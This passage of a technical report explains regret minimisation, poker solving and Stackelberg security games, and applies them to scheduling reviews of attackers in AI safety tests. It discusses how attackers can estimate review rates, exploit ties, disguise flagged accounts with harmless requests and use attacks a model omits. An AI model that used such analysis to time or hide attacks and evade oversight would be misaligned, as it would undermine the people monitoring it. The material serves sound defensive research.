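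Both methods guarantee a gap proportional to 1/T after T iterations, so making the answer ten times more accurate takes about ten times as many iterations. The constant depends on the game and the regulariser, and it can be large for a deep tree.

### One step of regret matching

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) dates from 2007 and has a weaker guarantee, but most of the successful poker programs used it. It needs no step size. For each move at each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the player's actual mixture. This total is the move's regret. Regret matching then plays the moves with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets, and doesn't play the others. If no move has positive regret, it plays all moves with equal probability.

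CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights the value of a move by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the information set, but leaves out the player's own probability of going there. The attacker in the example therefore judges its round-two moves as if it had chosen to wait.

Starting from uniform play, one iteration goes as follows. The defender's values have the opposite sign from the attacker's payoffs.

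| Decision | Move | Value of the move | Value of the mixture | Regret | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, round two | Attack | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| | Quit | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Attacker, round one | Attack | 0 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| | Wait | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Defender, round two | Review | −1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| | Leave unused | −3/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Defender, round one | Review | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
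| | Save | −1/2 | −1/8 | −3/8 | 0 |

As in mirror descent, the calculation starts at the last decisions and works back to the first. The attacker's mixture earns 1/4 in round two, which becomes the value of waiting in round one, and the defender's −1/2 in round two becomes the value of saving the review.

After this step, the attacker waits and then attacks, while the defender reviews round one. Each responds sensibly to the other's old strategy, but when both change together, the attack always succeeds. A best-responding attacker gets 1 against the new defender, compared with 0.5 against the uniform one.

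### Why the averages approach equilibrium

Repeating the calculation shows what happens next. The table follows the defender, with the attacker updating at the same time.

| Iteration | Reviews round one | Reviews round two | Reviews neither | Best response to latest plan | Best response to average plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
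| 3 | 3/16 | 13/16 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The defender keeps switching from one round to the other in response to the attacker. At iteration 5 the attacker switches too, and attacks in round one with probability 9/10. Although each side's latest strategy keeps changing, the average of all the defender's plans so far is much harder to exploit than its latest plan. The average does not improve at every step, as the last row shows, but it has to improve in the long run.

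The reason is a short piece of algebra. Over T iterations, the attacker's total regret is what its best fixed plan would have earned minus what it actually earned. The best fixed plan earns T times the best response to the defender's average plan, because the payoff is linear in y. The defender's total regret is what it actually conceded minus T times the least it could have conceded against the attacker's average plan. In a zero-sum game the attacker's earnings equal the defender's concessions, so the two actual amounts cancel when we add the regrets:

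gap of the average plans = (attacker's regret + defender's regret)/T.

If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. This argument applies to the players' average realisation plans, not their latest ones. A program that averages move probabilities instead has to weight each iteration by the probability that the player's own moves reach the information set.

With regret matching, each player's regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes up to a hundred times as many iterations. Each iteration requires one sweep of the game tree or, in the sequence form, one sweep of each player's decisions and one multiplication by A for each player.

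A variant called CFR+ resets every negative regret to zero after each iteration and is much faster in practice. In the example, the attacker's regret for attacking in round one falls to −17/8 after two iterations, and the attacker doesn't try the move again until several good results have made up that deficit. With CFR+ the attacker would switch to round one at iteration 4 instead of iteration 5. Deficits can grow far larger in a long computation, and CFR+ can then save far more iterations.

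### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

CFR+ produced the first solution of a poker game that people play for money, heads-up limit Texas hold'em. In this game, two players bet fixed amounts over four rounds. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after symmetric hands are merged, about a thousand times more than any earlier solution had covered.

Storing one strategy and one set of regrets for the game would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded and compressed the numbers, which brought the total down to 10.9 terabytes, and kept them on disk. They cut the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over 199 machines, with one more machine for the opening of the game. The 200 machines had 4,800 processor cores. One iteration took 61 minutes on average, and all 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days.

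The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.) To judge whether this was small enough to call the game solved, the researchers imagined an opponent who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck alone moves the average result over that many hands by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind, so the opponent would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. The researchers therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved". The solution also proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

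Cepheus uses the latest strategy that CFR+ produced. The researchers also computed the average strategy, but found it more exploitable and discarded it. In experiments, the latest strategies of CFR+ had approached equilibrium, though no theorem guaranteed that they would. The researchers did not need a theorem because they could calculate the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

### Theory catches up with practice

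For years, methods with better guarantees than CFR+ were slower in practice, partly because of the regulariser. Kroer and colleagues found better constants for the dilated entropy regulariser, which improved the guaranteed speed by a factor that grows exponentially with the depth of the game. After further hand-tuning, their excessive gap technique beat CFR+ in experiments. But two years later, Farina and colleagues found that although optimistic mirror descent did very well on a small matrix game and on Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, CFR+ was still faster on deeper trees.

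A better regulariser is unlikely to help much more. The speed of a first-order method depends on the ratio of how widely the regulariser varies over the treeplex to how sharply it curves. In *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) show that for dilated entropy with all constants equal to 1, this ratio is the logarithm of the number of reduced pure strategies, and that no regulariser can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. By the earlier count, a player with five stages, two actions and two signals has about two billion reduced strategies. The logarithm of that is 21.5, whereas the best previous bound, ignoring constants, would be about 1,000.

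Other work has improved the guarantee of regret matching, which was already fast. The leading variant in most tests, predictive regret matching plus, predicts the next regrets from the last ones. But on one game with three moves per player, its gap after T iterations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) traces this to the length of the regret vector, which works like the inverse of a step size. When the vector gets shorter, the player takes bigger steps, and the opponent can no longer predict them. The paper's method, IREG-PRM+, shifts the regrets at each iteration so that the vector never gets shorter. It guarantees a gap proportional to 1/T for the players' average strategies in matrix games, needs no tuning, and matches or beats the predictive variant on benchmark games.

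For games with several stages, their proof covers only those with an equilibrium in which both players use every move. This serious restriction excludes even the small example above, because a defender in equilibrium never leaves its saved review unused.

The latest strategies of IREG-PRM+ also converged quickly in experiments. Li and Huang (2026) explain this in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* by showing that the regret vector stops growing at some finite length, so the step size settles and the method then behaves like one with a fixed step. They prove that the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is linear, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, provided the final step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. Of 216 random games, 184 reached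 a measurable limit, and all 184 met this condition.

This would be useful in large games, because a program with a reliable latest strategy does not need to store an average as well. But the proof is for matrix games. On Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, a six-card game with two betting rounds, Li and Huang tested only whether the growth of the regret vector tracks the gap. It tracked the gap closely, so it can be used to monitor progress with little computation between full calculations of exploitability.

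### Test games and measured speeds

The choice of variant matters a great deal in practice. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) compared four variants on twelve games after 1,000 iterations each. The table gives exploitability in ten-thousandths for three of the games, with the players updating in turn. Discounted CFR gradually reduces the influence of old regrets. Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards, and the hold'em endgame starts at the third betting round.

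| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 144 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.62 |
| Battleship | 40 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 0.002 |
| Hold'em endgame | 525 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 9.9 |

Predictive CFR+ performed best on six of the twelve games and discounted CFR on the other six. Alternating updates, in which the second player responds to the first player's new strategy, beat simultaneous updates in 44 of 48 comparisons. Each alternating iteration takes about twice as much work, but most of the advantage remained after adjusting for that.

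The other big gain of 2026 came from graphics processors, which are fast when they can do the same operation on many numbers at once. Walking through a game tree does not naturally fit that pattern, so Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR in the sequence form as a series of matrix operations, one for each level of a player's decision tree. On a battleship game with 52 million nodes, their program ran about 4,100 times faster than the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a standard software library. On Kuhn poker, which has 58 nodes, it ran 360 times slower, because starting the processor's operations took longer than the arithmetic.

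To reduce that overhead, Li and Huang's program works out the full list of operations once, records it and replays it at each iteration. This is possible because the shape of the tree never changes between iterations. The table shows the time per iteration, in milliseconds, for their program and Kim and Sandholm's, both on the same type of graphics processor, and for LiteEFG, a fast open-source solver running on one processor thread.

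| Game | States | GPU-CFR | Kim and Sandholm | LiteEFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 0.113 | 9.057 | 0.008 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 0.304 | 12.860 | 1.233 |
| Battleship | 209,941 | 0.380 | 14.393 | 80.952 |
| Liar's dice | 294,876 | 0.556 | 16.545 | 102.880 |
| Hold'em endgame | 433,610 | 0.397 | 11.893 | 102.160 |

The time on the graphics processor depends mainly on the depth of the tree and barely on the number of states. It therefore suits a model of a safety test with few stages but many possible requests and responses. There are exceptions, such as a poker endgame with 36 million states, nearly all of them leaves, on which Kim and Sandholm's program was slightly faster, at 11.8 seconds for 1,000 iterations against 13.9.

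These programs make solving faster without making much larger games solvable, since the tree still has to fit in memory.

### Linear programming as a rival

Linear programming has become competitive again. Zhang and Sandholm noticed that the huge payoff matrices of poker contain a lot of repetition. The better hand wins the pot, so if both players' hands are listed in order of strength, every entry on one side of the diagonal has the same form. Their algorithm writes such a matrix as the product of two much sparser matrices, plus a small remainder.

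The method compresses a triangle of nonzero entries by cutting out the largest square block, describing it with one column and one row, and repeating the process on the two remaining smaller triangles. A triangle with 1,024 hands on each side has over half a million entries, and this method needs about 10,000. For the endgame with 53.6 million entries, the algorithm reduced the count to 481,967.

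The next table compares the faster of two standard linear-programme solvers with the best variant of CFR, each on one processor core. The solvers used the compressed matrix where compression helped.

| Game | Payoff entries | Linear programme (seconds) | CFR (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 9 cards | 30,924 | 0.08 | 901 |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 board | 1,201,284 | 17 | 86,284 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 1,574,400 | 267 | 1,081 |
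| No-limit hold'em endgame | 53,585,621 | 295 | 11,893 |

Zhang and Sandholm extrapolated the CFR times above 7,200 seconds. They also required high accuracy in most of these games, which favours linear programming, since CFR finds a rough answer early and then improves slowly. The two methods were closer when the CFR program was written specially for poker. Linear programming was still thousands of times more accurate after the same running time on eight endgames from the last betting round. On a larger endgame with two betting rounds left, the poker program used 133 megabytes of memory, while the linear-programming solvers needed between 887 and 1,545 megabytes.

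Those tests predate the new graphics-processor solvers, so they do not show which approach is faster today. For a safety test whose payoff matrix has up to a few million entries, a linear programme is still the obvious thing to try first. Its answer is exact up to rounding, and its dual proves the answer is right.

### When the solved game is an abstraction

A model of a real safety test is always an abstraction, because no developer can list every prompt an attacker might write. Developers have to group prompts into classes, as the early poker programs grouped hands. An exploitability of ε in the model applies to the real test only as far as the model is accurate.

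Errors in the payoffs do limited damage. If the model includes every move and gets the players' information right, but each payoff may be wrong by up to δ, then an attacker can gain at most δ more than the model predicts against the chosen defence. The true value of the game may also differ from the model's by up to δ, so the real exploitability is at most ε + 2δ. The damage from a missing move has no such limit. If one style of attack gets past the deep review in the two-round test and the model leaves it out, the attacker can get 1 against a defence whose calculated value is 0. More solver iterations will not reveal the problem. Some poker abstractions also make a player forget earlier information, which breaks the assumption of perfect recall.

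Poker shows how large the effect can be, because researchers can compute exploitability in the full game. Bowling and colleagues did this for a series of programs that had played in competitions. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 of these units per hand from a weaker opponent.

| Program | Loss to the best response | Loss to Cepheus |
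|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 from it. Hyperborean 2009 used a finer abstraction that its makers solved in separate pieces. It did better than its predecessors against Cepheus but was far more exploitable. Results against strong opponents are therefore weak evidence of how a strategy would do in the worst case. Similarly, a defence that has survived a competent red team could still do much worse against the best possible attack, and the developer cannot compute how much worse because nobody has the full game tree.

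The last two competition programs in the table used the same abstraction. CFR-BR searches within that abstraction for the strategy that does best against an unrestricted opponent, and this cut exploitability by almost two-thirds. A developer could do the same by modelling its own side coarsely and the attacker's side in as much detail as the computer can handle. The resulting strategy would defend against every attack in the detailed model, even if the defender cannot tell some of those attacks apart.

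Poker programs can also repair the abstraction during play. Brown and Sandholm use subgame solving, which starts from an approximate solution of the whole game and improves it for the part the players have reached. They adapted it to respond to moves that the original abstraction left out, such as an unusual bet. The method must still account for the rest of the game, because with hidden information the best play in one part can depend on what would have happened in parts the players never reached. The program must also recognise the new move, which is easy for a bet but much harder for an attack whose wording conceals its purpose.

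## Airport patrols and commitment to a random schedule

Someone planning an attack on an airport can watch the police for weeks beforehand and learn how often they guard each entrance, whereas poker players learn about each other only by playing. Unlike in poker, the attacker's gain also may not equal the defender's loss. Security researchers handle both features with a Stackelberg commitment, in which the defender first fixes a random schedule and the attacker then learns its probabilities and responds. The name comes from a model of two competing firms in which one fixes its output before the other.

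### Checkpoints and dog patrols in Los Angeles

The best-known example is ARMOR, a program described in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* by Pita, Jain and colleagues. From August 2007 it helped the police at Los Angeles International Airport decide where and when to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November 2007 it also assigned dog teams to terminals. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*), so anyone who noted the sequence could predict the next location.

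In ARMOR's model, the police choose a combination of checkpoints or dog patrols, and the attacker chooses a road or terminal to attack, or stays away. The attacker knows how likely each combination is, but not which one the police have drawn for the day. The largest game had 784 options for the police and eight for the attacker, one for each of seven terminals and one for staying away. The payoffs reflect the likely damage and the chance of catching the attacker, which is lower at a checkpoint with heavy traffic. They are not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity.

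The police did not know what kind of attacker they would face, so the model allowed up to four types, each with its own payoffs and probability. With just one type, a program can find the best commitment by taking the attacker's options in turn, as Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains. Let xᵢ be the probability of police option i, and let Rᵢⱼ and Cᵢⱼ be the payoffs to the police and the attacker if the attacker chooses j. For each j, the program solves:

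- maximise Σᵢ xᵢRᵢⱼ
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢCᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ xᵢCᵢₖ for every other option k, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0

The first constraint makes j a best response for the attacker. The solution with the highest police payoff is the best commitment.

For one type of attacker with eight options, eight linear programmes are enough, but with four types there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses to check. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, instead uses a single mixed-integer linear programme, in which yes-or-no variables record each type's response. On a week of dog-patrol data, DOBSS solved the case with four types within 80 seconds, while the method with separate linear programmes could not solve cases with more than two types in 20 minutes.

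ARMOR then draws a schedule using the optimal probabilities. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for example after a tip-off, and the program warns them if their changes seriously distort the probabilities.

### What a defender gains by committing

ARMOR computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This consists of a mixed strategy for the defender and a rule that gives the attacker's response to every strategy the defender might choose. It has to meet three conditions:

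- The attacker's response always maximises the attacker's own payoff.
- If several responses do so, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender.
- Given this rule, no other strategy would give the defender a higher payoff.

The word "strong" refers to the favourable treatment of ties. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

A defender gains nothing by committing to its strategy in a zero-sum game. If it commits, it has to prepare for the attacker's most damaging response, but its Nash strategy already does that, so it gets the value of the game either way.

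Commitment can help in a general-sum game because it can change what the attacker wants to do. Conitzer illustrates this with the following game, in which the row player commits. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is always better for the row player than Down. If both players choose at the same time, the column player expects Up and plays Left, so the row player gets 1. By committing to Down, the row player makes Right the best response and gets 2. Committing to play Down with probability 0.51 is better still, because Right remains the best response and the row player gets an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. A non-binding announcement would achieve nothing, because the row player would still prefer to switch to Up.

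If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, commitment never makes the defender worse off. The defender can commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the attacker will then choose a response at least as good for the defender as the equilibrium one. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version of this result that does not rely on favourable ties, by comparing the whole range of payoffs that the committing player might receive.

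### A review with a price

A small example shows how much commitment could help the defender in a safety test. Suppose that a review always catches an attack and adds 1 to the defender's loss. A successful attack adds 10, and a caught attack adds nothing. The attacker gets 1 for a success, −1 if caught and 0 for staying away. Each cell gives the defender's loss and then the attacker's payoff.

| | Attack | Stay away |
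|---|---|---|
| Review | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| No review | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always reviews, the attacker stays away, so the defender would rather skip the review, and then the attacker returns. In the only Nash equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two choices. If the defender reviews with probability r, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, which is zero at r = 1/2. If the attacker attacks with probability a, the defender's expected loss is 10a without a review and 1 with one, and these are equal at a = 1/10. The defender's expected loss in equilibrium is therefore 1.

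A cautious defender might treat the game as zero-sum, assuming that the attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible. The average loss from an attack would then be r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 9r. This is never less than r, the loss without an attack, so the attacker would attack. The defender's loss is smallest at r = 1, so the defender always reviews. The loss is again 1, but it is now certain, whatever the attacker wants.

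A defender that can commit to a review rate r does better. The attacker stays away only if 1 − 2r is at most 0, so the lowest rate that can deter it is 1/2. At that rate the attacker is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender loses only 0.5. If the defender instead accepts an attack, its best rate is also 1/2, but it loses 5.5, so it chooses to deter the attacker.

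The defender reviews half the time with or without commitment. Commitment changes only the attacker's behaviour, from attacking one time in ten to never attacking. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in inspection games with several rounds, where the inspector commits to the schedule it would have used anyway and the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain.

The commitment has to be believable, because once the attacker stays away, every review looks like a waste. Outsiders can see an airport's patrols and would notice if they stopped. A developer whose reviews happen out of sight would need some other proof, such as an outside auditor's checks of the review rate.

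### When a Stackelberg schedule is also a Nash schedule

An attacker may be unable to observe the schedule, or may not bother to. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, ask what a defender should do when it does not know whether the attacker has observed the schedule. They study games in which the attacker hits exactly one target and the defender spreads a limited number of guards over the targets. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target has a guard. A guard there always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

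If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore use a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The defender also doesn't need to know which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

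The proof begins by showing that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. We can therefore replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's and again solve the game with the linear programme for zero-sum games. The defender's Nash strategies stay the same, although the attacker's may change.

If a commitment leaves the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could add cover to every target that the attacker likes best while keeping them all slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker would still hit one of them, but it would be better protected, so the original commitment cannot have been the best. The condition matters because adjusting the cover this precisely may require the defender to leave one target unguarded without affecting the others.

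The dog patrols meet the condition because each team covers one terminal. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which has used a similar program called IRIS since 2009, does not meet it because a marshal has to fly out and back. Having the marshal pose as an ordinary passenger on one of the flights would work only if the attacker believed the marshal would not step in during a hijacking.

Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example in which a single guard can cover four targets only in fixed pairs. The attacker cares only about the first pair, targets 1 and 2. If the guard covers that pair with probability c, the attacker gets 5 − 3c from attacking target 1 and 4 − c from attacking target 2. The defender gets 9 + c if the attacker hits target 1 and −3 + c if the attacker hits target 2, so the defender strongly prefers an attack on target 1.

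With commitment, the defender sets c = 1/2, the highest value at which attacking target 1 is still a best response, and gets 9.5. Without commitment, the defender has no reason to guard the other pair, so it sets c = 1. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the defender would always cover target 2 and add target 1 two-thirds of the time. That strategy is both optimal with commitment and a Nash strategy.

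In experiments with random games, Stackelberg strategies were nearly always Nash strategies even without the condition. They often aren't, however, if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a red team with several accounts might. In one example, the attacker can hit two of three targets, and the defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked, or 10 if it has a guard. A committed defender guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time to steer the attacker to the other two, and loses 5 in total. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves the sensitive target unguarded, because a guard there reduces the loss by only 1, and loses 12.5 in total.

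The review example is not a security game in this sense, because staying away earns the attacker 0 whether or not the defender reviews. Reviewing half the time is still a Nash strategy, but commitment reduces the defender's loss only if the attacker can observe the schedule. If the attacker cannot observe it and attacks one time in ten, the defender loses 1 at any review rate.

### The problem with ties

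At exactly r = 1/2, the attacker in the review example expects the same payoff whether it attacks or stays away. If it attacks, the defender's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 5.5. If the defender instead reviews 55% of the time, an attack loses the attacker 0.1 on average, so a rational attacker stays away and the defender's expected loss is 0.55. Even 50.1% would be enough to deter an attacker that knows the exact rate and always maximises its payoff.

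Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that such ties are typical in general-sum games. They call a commitment unstable if the attacker has another best response that is worse for the defender. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions, with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

The example shows why. While the attacker's response stays the same, the defender's loss is linear in r, so the optimum must lie at an end of one of the line segments. The ends are at r = 0 and r = 1, which are pure strategies, and at r = 1/2, where the attacker switches from attacking to staying away. In games with more options, an optimal mixed commitment also lies where the attacker is indifferent between at least two responses. With random payoffs, those responses would almost never be equally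 good for the defender.

In zero-sum games this coincidence always happens. If two responses give the attacker the same payoff, they also give the defender the same payoff, because the defender's payoff is the attacker's with the sign reversed. Every optimal commitment is therefore stable, including the random choice between two safeguards in the first example of this report. The theorem does not contradict this, because payoffs drawn at random have zero probability of being exactly opposed.

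Games that are almost zero-sum are nearly as safe. If the defender's payoff always lies within δ of the negative of the attacker's, a bad tie-break can lower the defender's payoff by at most 2δ. This may be why ties did little harm in ARMOR's model. Taylor and colleagues compared attackers that broke ties in the defender's favour, at random and against the defender, and found little difference in the defender's payoff from dog patrols. But Bulinski and colleagues show that when payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, an optimal mixed commitment is unlikely to have only a small gap between the defender's payoffs from the good and bad responses.

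### Attackers who misjudge the schedule or their own interests

A margin of five percentage points leaves little room for error if the attacker has to estimate the review rate. Suppose the attacker watches 20 rounds and attacks if it sees fewer than ten reviews. With a true rate of 55%, it wrongly concludes that attacking is worthwhile about 25% of the time, which raises the defender's expected loss to about 1.67. At a rate of 70%, it makes this mistake less than 2% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.75.

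People also sometimes choose an option slightly worse than their best one. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT program, in use in the port of Boston since April 2011, allows for this when it schedules when each boat patrol starts, which areas it visits and what the crew does there. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, assume that attackers study the patrols before choosing a target, but may not choose the best one. Their model, quantal response, makes the probability of attacking each target proportional to e raised to the power λu, where u is the attacker's expected payoff there. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses blindly, and as λ grows the choice approaches a perfect best response. The researchers considered values between 0.5 and 4 plausible and used 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range.

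The effect of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, which ran from −5 to 10 in Boston but from −1 to 1 in the review example, so λ = 10 in the review example is roughly comparable to the value used in Boston. The table shows the defender's expected loss against three kinds of attacker.

| Review rate | Best response, good tie-break | Best response, bad tie-break | Quantal response, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
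| 50% | 0.50 | 5.50 | 3.00 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| 71% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the quantal attacker, the defender's best review rate is about 71%. That is more often than a perfectly rational attacker would require, but still less often than reviewing every time.

PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum for simplicity, so the minimax schedule would have guaranteed the value of the game against any attacker. The Coast Guard gave up part of that guarantee for better results against attackers who make mistakes. In simulations, PROTECT's schedule also performed better when crews didn't carry out the plan exactly. The minimax schedule tends to leave several targets equally attractive, so a lapse at any of them makes it the attacker's best target.

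Another approach, the robust Stackelberg equilibrium, does not need a model of the attacker's mistakes. It assumes that the attacker will pick whichever response hurts the defender most among those within δ of the attacker's best payoff. In the review example, the defender has to review slightly more than (1 + δ)/2 of the time. A rate of 55% is just too low for δ = 0.1, because an attacker willing to lose 0.1 might attack anyway and leave the defender with a loss of 5.05. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods for games whose best commitment is mixed, but warn that the computations do not scale to large games.

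All these commitments depend on knowing what the attacker wants. If a successful attack were worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1, the defender would have to review two-thirds of the time to deter it, and a rate of 55% would be too low. The defender's own losses matter much less. Even if the defender lost 40 instead of 10 from a successful attack, committing to a rate of one half would still be optimal, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Always reviewing takes more effort but requires no knowledge of the attacker, whose motives in a real red-team exercise may be hard to establish.

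### Evidence from the airport, the harbour and the railway

In ARMOR's own model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. This comparison assumes that the model has the payoffs and the attacker's behaviour right. Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about behaviour with paid volunteers, who played attackers trying to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones whether the volunteers saw all, part or none of the defender's strategy.

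The record at the airport is harder to interpret. Police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009, but by then a larger security budget was also paying for several checkpoints at once instead of one. Pita and colleagues caution that earlier arrests did not come from a controlled experiment. Nobody can count the attacks that a schedule deterred. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years based on internal evaluations.

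In Boston, the old patrols had been noticeably rare on one day of the week and frequent on another. PROTECT removed this pattern and made visits to the most valuable targets more consistent. A Coast Guard team that assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity without any extra boats, but at about the same time they had received better guidance on patrolling.

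The best field evidence comes from fare inspections on the Los Angeles rail system, where offences are frequent enough to count. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. Researchers then built a model that gives a patrol its next step from wherever it is. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers following its schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than officers following the usual ones. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) adds that the usual schedules did worse even though they drew on real-time knowledge.

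A chatbot developer is in some ways more like the rail inspectors than the airport police, because it sees many attempts and could randomly assign different review schedules to different accounts. But such a trial would miss any attacks that the developer never recognised under either schedule.

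## Tracking an intruder, and commitment over several stages

The airport and harbour programs draw up a patrol schedule in advance, and the patrols follow it whatever they find. A guard who comes across fresh footprints should follow them. To plan for this, the defender has to commit to a strategy for a whole game tree, including a response to every piece of evidence that might turn up. The sequence form makes such a commitment short enough to write down, but finding the best commitment is much harder than solving a zero-sum game.

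### The search game

In *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Bošanský and Čermák (2015) test their method on a game in which an intruder starts on one side of a graph and tries to reach one of three destinations on the other side within a fixed number of steps. The defender controls two patrols, each confined to its own zone between the two sides.

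The attacker leaves traces at every location it visits, and a patrol that arrives later will find any that remain. The attacker can use a step to erase the traces at its current location. It cannot see where the patrols are, but it knows the defender's strategy, including how the patrols will react to a trace. The defender sees only the traces that the patrols find.

The defender earns 1 for catching the attacker. Each destination is worth a different amount to the attacker, between 1 and 2, and both players get 0 if time runs out. *Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games* (Karwowski and Mańdziuk, 2019) uses a version in which the attacker loses 1 if caught and the defender loses 1 if the attacker reaches a destination. The attacker cares which destination it reaches and the defender does not, so the game is not zero-sum.

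A one-shot schedule leaves out much of this game. If the patrols ignored traces, the attacker would have no reason to spend a step erasing them. In a safety test, flagged requests in an account's log are similar traces, and an attacker might spend a round on harmless requests to make the account look ordinary.

### One programme for the whole commitment

In a staged game, each attacker response is a plan, and there may be exponentially many plans. Solving a separate linear programme for each one becomes impractical, and each programme also needs a constraint for every other attacker plan.

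The sequence form replaces those constraints with one for each attacker sequence. Bošanský and Čermák then combine all the linear programmes into one mixed-integer programme, which chooses the defender's strategy and the attacker's response together. It has five groups of variables:

- y(τ), the weight of each defender sequence τ in an ordinary realisation plan
- x(σ), which is 1 if the attacker plays its sequence σ and 0 if not
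- u(I), the attacker's best expected payoff at information set I, weighted by the probability that the defender's moves lead there
- s(σ), the slack of a sequence, which is how far its last move falls short of the best move at the same information set
- p(z), the probability that play ends at leaf z

For each attacker sequence σ whose last move is at information set I, the programme requires

u(I) = s(σ) + the values u of the information sets that σ leads to + the payoffs that σ earns directly against y.

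It also requires 0 ≤ s(σ) ≤ M·(1 − x(σ)), where M is a large constant. If x(σ) = 1, the slack must be zero, so the attacker can play only best responses. If x(σ) = 0, the constraint allows any slack up to M.

The defender's expected payoff depends on products of x and y, which a linear programme can't contain. Because x is always 0 or 1, the programme can replace each product with p(z), the probability of reaching outcome z. Each p(z) can be no larger than the smaller of two values: the x of the attacker's sequence leading to z and the y of the defender's. In a game without chance moves, all the p(z) must add up to 1. Their upper limits also add up to 1, so every p(z) has to equal its limit. If the p(z) didn't have to add up to 1, the solver could set the probability of every bad outcome to zero.

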